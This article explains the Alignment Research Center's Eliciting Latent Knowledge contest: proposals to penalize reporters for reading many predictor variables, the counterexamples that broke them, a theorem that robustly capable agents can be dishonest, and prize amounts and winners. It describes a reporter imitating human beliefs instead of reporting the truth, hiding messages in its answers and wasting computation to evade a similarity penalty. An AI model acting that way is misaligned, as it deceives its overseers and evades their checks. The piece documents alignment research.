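$$U = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } D = y^*\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\qquad \tilde U = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } D = E\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In training, $E$ always equals $y^*$, so both functions reward the same policies, but they differ under some other condition. An agent that pursues $\tilde U$ everywhere is robustly capable throughout training, so an indifferent strategy may produce it.

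The theorem is in one way more general than ARC's counterexamples. Friedl and colleagues show that the problem arises even when the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables. It doesn't require an alien internal language or a predictor that stores facts in unpredictable places.

But the theorem doesn't cover the contest entries, which, like ARC's original penalty, are not meant to be indifferent. The formal model can't represent such penalties, because it describes an agent only by the policies it produces and has no activations for a penalty to measure. The case against the entries still rests on ARC's counterexamples. Friedl and colleagues propose no solution, but they mention feedback from interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings, as a subject for future research.

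They also prove that, under some conditions on the environment, every robustly capable agent is dishonest if the evaluator makes training mistakes that the agent can learn to predict. A regularizer that tolerates some labeling errors could still favor an honest agent, but that agent would not count as robustly capable.

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned to a more basic open problem that it called central to its approach to ELK. The presumption is a rule for making estimates without a proof by treating two quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think they are connected. A formal version could support the mechanistic explanations of neural networks that ARC is now looking for.

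## Who won, what they were paid and why ARC paid

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) found a counterexample to every approach in this category but still gave prizes to people who proposed these approaches, because the contest did not require a solution to ELK. ARC offered $5,000 for any training strategy that handled all the counterexamples it had already described. A winning strategy could still have a counterexample, but only one that relied on a new assumption about the predictor or the human.

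The top prize was $50,000, for a strategy ARC had not considered that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. Intermediate prizes could go to promising ideas ARC already knew about, or to entries that clarified the problem or included a new counterexample. People could submit several proposals, but might earn little more than they would for their best one. ARC reserved the final decision and warned that the rules "aren't fully precise".

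### A bar that could rise

The contest opened in early January 2022. ARC first planned to take entries until the end of the month, then moved the deadline to 10 February and finally to 15 February. It judged entries received before 14 January as a first round and posted the full results on 9 March.

Later entrants could face a harder test. If several people submitted similar ideas, ARC might publish the idea with a counterexample that all new entries then had to handle. ARC had done something similar when it announced the contest, giving four people a total of $11,000 in retroactive prizes for existing proposals and adding the counterexamples to its list.

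That list described nine features of a difficult case. A new strategy had to work when all nine held at once, or its author had to argue that some were impossible. The fifth feature came from the penalty on downstream variables. It was that a model answering a question may be able to predict what a person will believe before it knows the truth. ARC advised anyone proposing a regularizer to have at least one concrete case with all nine features in which the regularizer favored the direct translator.

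Entrants also could not change how the predictor was trained, because doing so could make it much worse at predicting, according to a reply under the contest announcement. This ruled out training the predictor to store each fact in a known place, which would help a reporter that reads only a few activations. The reply included a guess that training a reporter might take 10% as much compute as training the predictor, so doubling the reporter's compute would be tolerable. At that rate, training 273 reporters on random subsets, as in the earlier illustration, would take about 27 times as much compute as training the predictor.

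### Why these entries were a borderline case

The fifth feature alone does not defeat a penalty on the number of variables a reporter reads. Suppose that at step 20 the predictor computes what a viewer will believe, spread over 60 variables, and at step 50 it computes the truth in only five. The fifth feature holds, but the penalty still favors the honest reporter. To defeat the penalty, the breaker must also specify that determining the viewer's belief takes fewer variables than determining the truth.

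This assumption is new, though the idea behind it is largely familiar. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) found it a little ambiguous whether entries deserved a prize when the counterexample to them was so similar to its old one. It mostly avoided deciding, because most of the proposals had other ingredients that required a more complex counterexample. ARC did not say what each entrant had added.

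The additions probably mattered, because a penalty that only counts variables also has trouble with the third feature, human concepts that depend on a large share of the predictor's variables. If that share is 1% of ten trillion, the direct translator must read 100 billion variables. A minute of video with 30 frames a second and a million numbers per frame contains only 1.8 billion numbers, so the human simulator could read the whole video and still get the smaller penalty, without any shortcut. ARC did not make this argument, but it follows from the case that ARC told entrants to consider.

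Entries that limited the reporter to a fixed set of activations had a clearer claim to a prize, because ARC defeated them with a predictor that stores facts in unpredictable places, which none of the nine features involves. An entry that combined a fixed set with a penalty on the number of activations could therefore qualify even if the penalty alone did not.

ARC made a similar distinction in the largest category, where entrants proposed rewarding a reporter if its answers helped another AI. A reporter could cheat by hiding messages in the wording of its answers. ARC thought this was essentially always possible, so it did not consider it a new assumption and gave only honorable mentions to proposals that failed this way. Some proposals prevented this, so the breaker had to assume that the reporter could hide messages in its choice of a plausible story about the world. ARC considered that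 a substantial extra assumption and awarded those proposals prizes.

One losing entry resembled the winners. Its author proposed training a human simulator on purpose, then penalizing the real reporter for reading similar parts of the predictor or using a similar amount of computation. The author also gave a counterexample in which the reporter reads irrelevant activations and wastes computation until it no longer looks similar, and guessed that this weakness was too obvious for the entry to win. A penalty on the number of activations read is at least harder to evade, because reading irrelevant ones increases the penalty.

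### The six winners

ARC listed six people in the category: Bryan Chen, Holden Karnofsky, Jacob Hilton, Kevin Wang, Maria Shakhova and Thane Ruthenis. It did not publish how much it paid in each category, and it let entrants decide whether to post their own proposals, so the public record does not show how much it paid for any particular version, such as the reconstructor.

*ELK First Round Contest Winners*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), covers 30 proposals from 25 people and lists some of the prize amounts. Shakhova received $5,000. Hilton received $10,000 for one proposal and shared $5,000 with Holly Mandel for another. ARC would also have awarded $15,000 for proposals from Karnofsky, but he was on its board and could not receive a prize.

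The first-round post does not assign these awards to categories, but the later lists give some clues. Shakhova appears only in this category, so the $5,000 was probably for an entry of this kind. Mandel appears in none of the lists, even though ARC named co-authors together elsewhere, so Hilton is more likely listed here for the $10,000 solo entry than for the one shared with Mandel. Karnofsky also appears in the category for reporters useful to another AI, and nothing shows how ARC would have divided the $15,000 between the two categories.

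Chen, Wang and Ruthenis are not among the first-round winners, so they must have won their prizes in the second half of the contest. The amounts are unknown, but ARC's prizes ranged from $5,000 to $20,000, so the three won between $15,000 and $60,000 in total if each won one prize. Adding $5,000 for Shakhova and $10,000 for Hilton brings the category's total to between $30,000 and $75,000. That range depends on the guesses about which of their entries belonged in this category.

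### The category within the contest

Across the whole contest, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. Of that, $250,000 went to 32 prizes, which averaged about $7,800, and the rest went to 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each.

This category had the second-most listings. In the table, a team counts as one listing. The last column gives first-round awards to people in each category, even if the award was for a different kind of entry.

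| Category | Listings | First-round awards to people listed |
|---|---|---|
| Make the reporter useful to another AI | 16 | Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, $10,000; Karnofsky, $15,000 (unpaid) |
| Penalize depending on too many parts of the predictor | 6 | Hilton, $10,000, and $5,000 shared with Mandel; Shakhova, $5,000; Karnofsky, the same unpaid $15,000 |
| Train a sequence of reporters | 3 | None |
| Compress the predictor's state | 2 | "P", $10,000 |
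| Require the reporter to be continuous | 1 | Sam Marks, $20,000 |
| Use the reporter to define causal interventions | 1 | None |
| Total | 29 | |

The table is only a rough guide to how many prizes each idea won. Its listings add up to 29, three fewer than the 32 prizes. The gap is five if the 32 exclude Karnofsky's unpaid award, because Karnofsky is listed twice. Scott Viteri won $10,000 in the first round but appears in no category. ARC also discussed a seventh prize-winning strategy without naming anyone who proposed it. In that strategy, the predictor hands some of its work to an AI that reasons with the human's concepts. ARC told one entrant that it had been inconsistent about whether it listed people more than once.

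Marks won $20,000, the largest award with a known recipient. The proposal would penalize a reporter whose answers change abruptly when the world changes only a little. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that describes the world in sentences, where inserting "not" barely changes the text but greatly changes its meaning. This counterexample differs more from the nine listed features than the counterexample to counting variables does, which may help explain the larger prize, though ARC gave no reasons for individual sums.

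The seven awards listed in the first-round post total $70,000, an average of $10,000. (The post gives the number of winners as eight but names only seven, unless Karnofsky is counted.) If those seven awards are among the 32, the other 25 prizes shared $180,000, an average of $7,200. Giving each of the 25 the $5,000 minimum would have left $55,000, enough to raise at most 11 of them to $10,000, so at least 14 were smaller than that. Chen, Wang and Ruthenis may well have received less than $10,000, but the totals are not enough to confirm this.

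The rate of winning also seems to have fallen. ARC gave seven awards for the first 30 proposals (23%) and about 25 for the remaining 167 (15%). Later entrants may have had more counterexamples to answer, or their proposals may have been weaker on average. The judging may also have contributed, since ARC admitted that its standards were "slightly inconsistent" between the two halves of the contest.

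ARC also said it had made many fuzzy judgment calls and no doubt plenty of mistakes, which it did not have time to correct. Mark Xu was handling all the reviews when ARC extended the deadline in January. ARC warned that failing to win did not consistently indicate a proposal's value, because many interesting entries had not met the formal condition. Likewise, a $10,000 prize does not reliably show that an approach was closer to working than one that won $5,000.

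### What ARC wanted from the contest

ARC paid for strategies it could already break partly because it wanted to recruit. Karnofsky wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that the contest existed mostly to find people ARC might hire. ARC, then only Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, worried that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed. ARC wrote in its announcement that a major purpose was to support people while they learned enough about the problem to start contributing.

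For that purpose, it was a promising sign when an entrant independently reached an idea ARC already had. This happened more often than ARC expected. ARC reported that most entries explored approaches it had also considered, though several contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. The largest prize was $20,000, so nobody received the $50,000 reserved for the best new strategies.

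One recipient of a retroactive prize, who had joined the forum about a month earlier, wrote under the announcement that the award made them want to try harder at ELK. Another participant later recalled that ELK became one of the main topics of conversation among AI safety researchers in Berkeley in January and February 2022, and that people held weekend retreats on it. This participant learned most from watching ARC propose strategies and break them, but said many people were unsure how ELK fitted into a larger plan for alignment. The participant would also have preferred to rank proposals by how much they reduced the chance of failure, instead of rejecting each one after a single counterexample.
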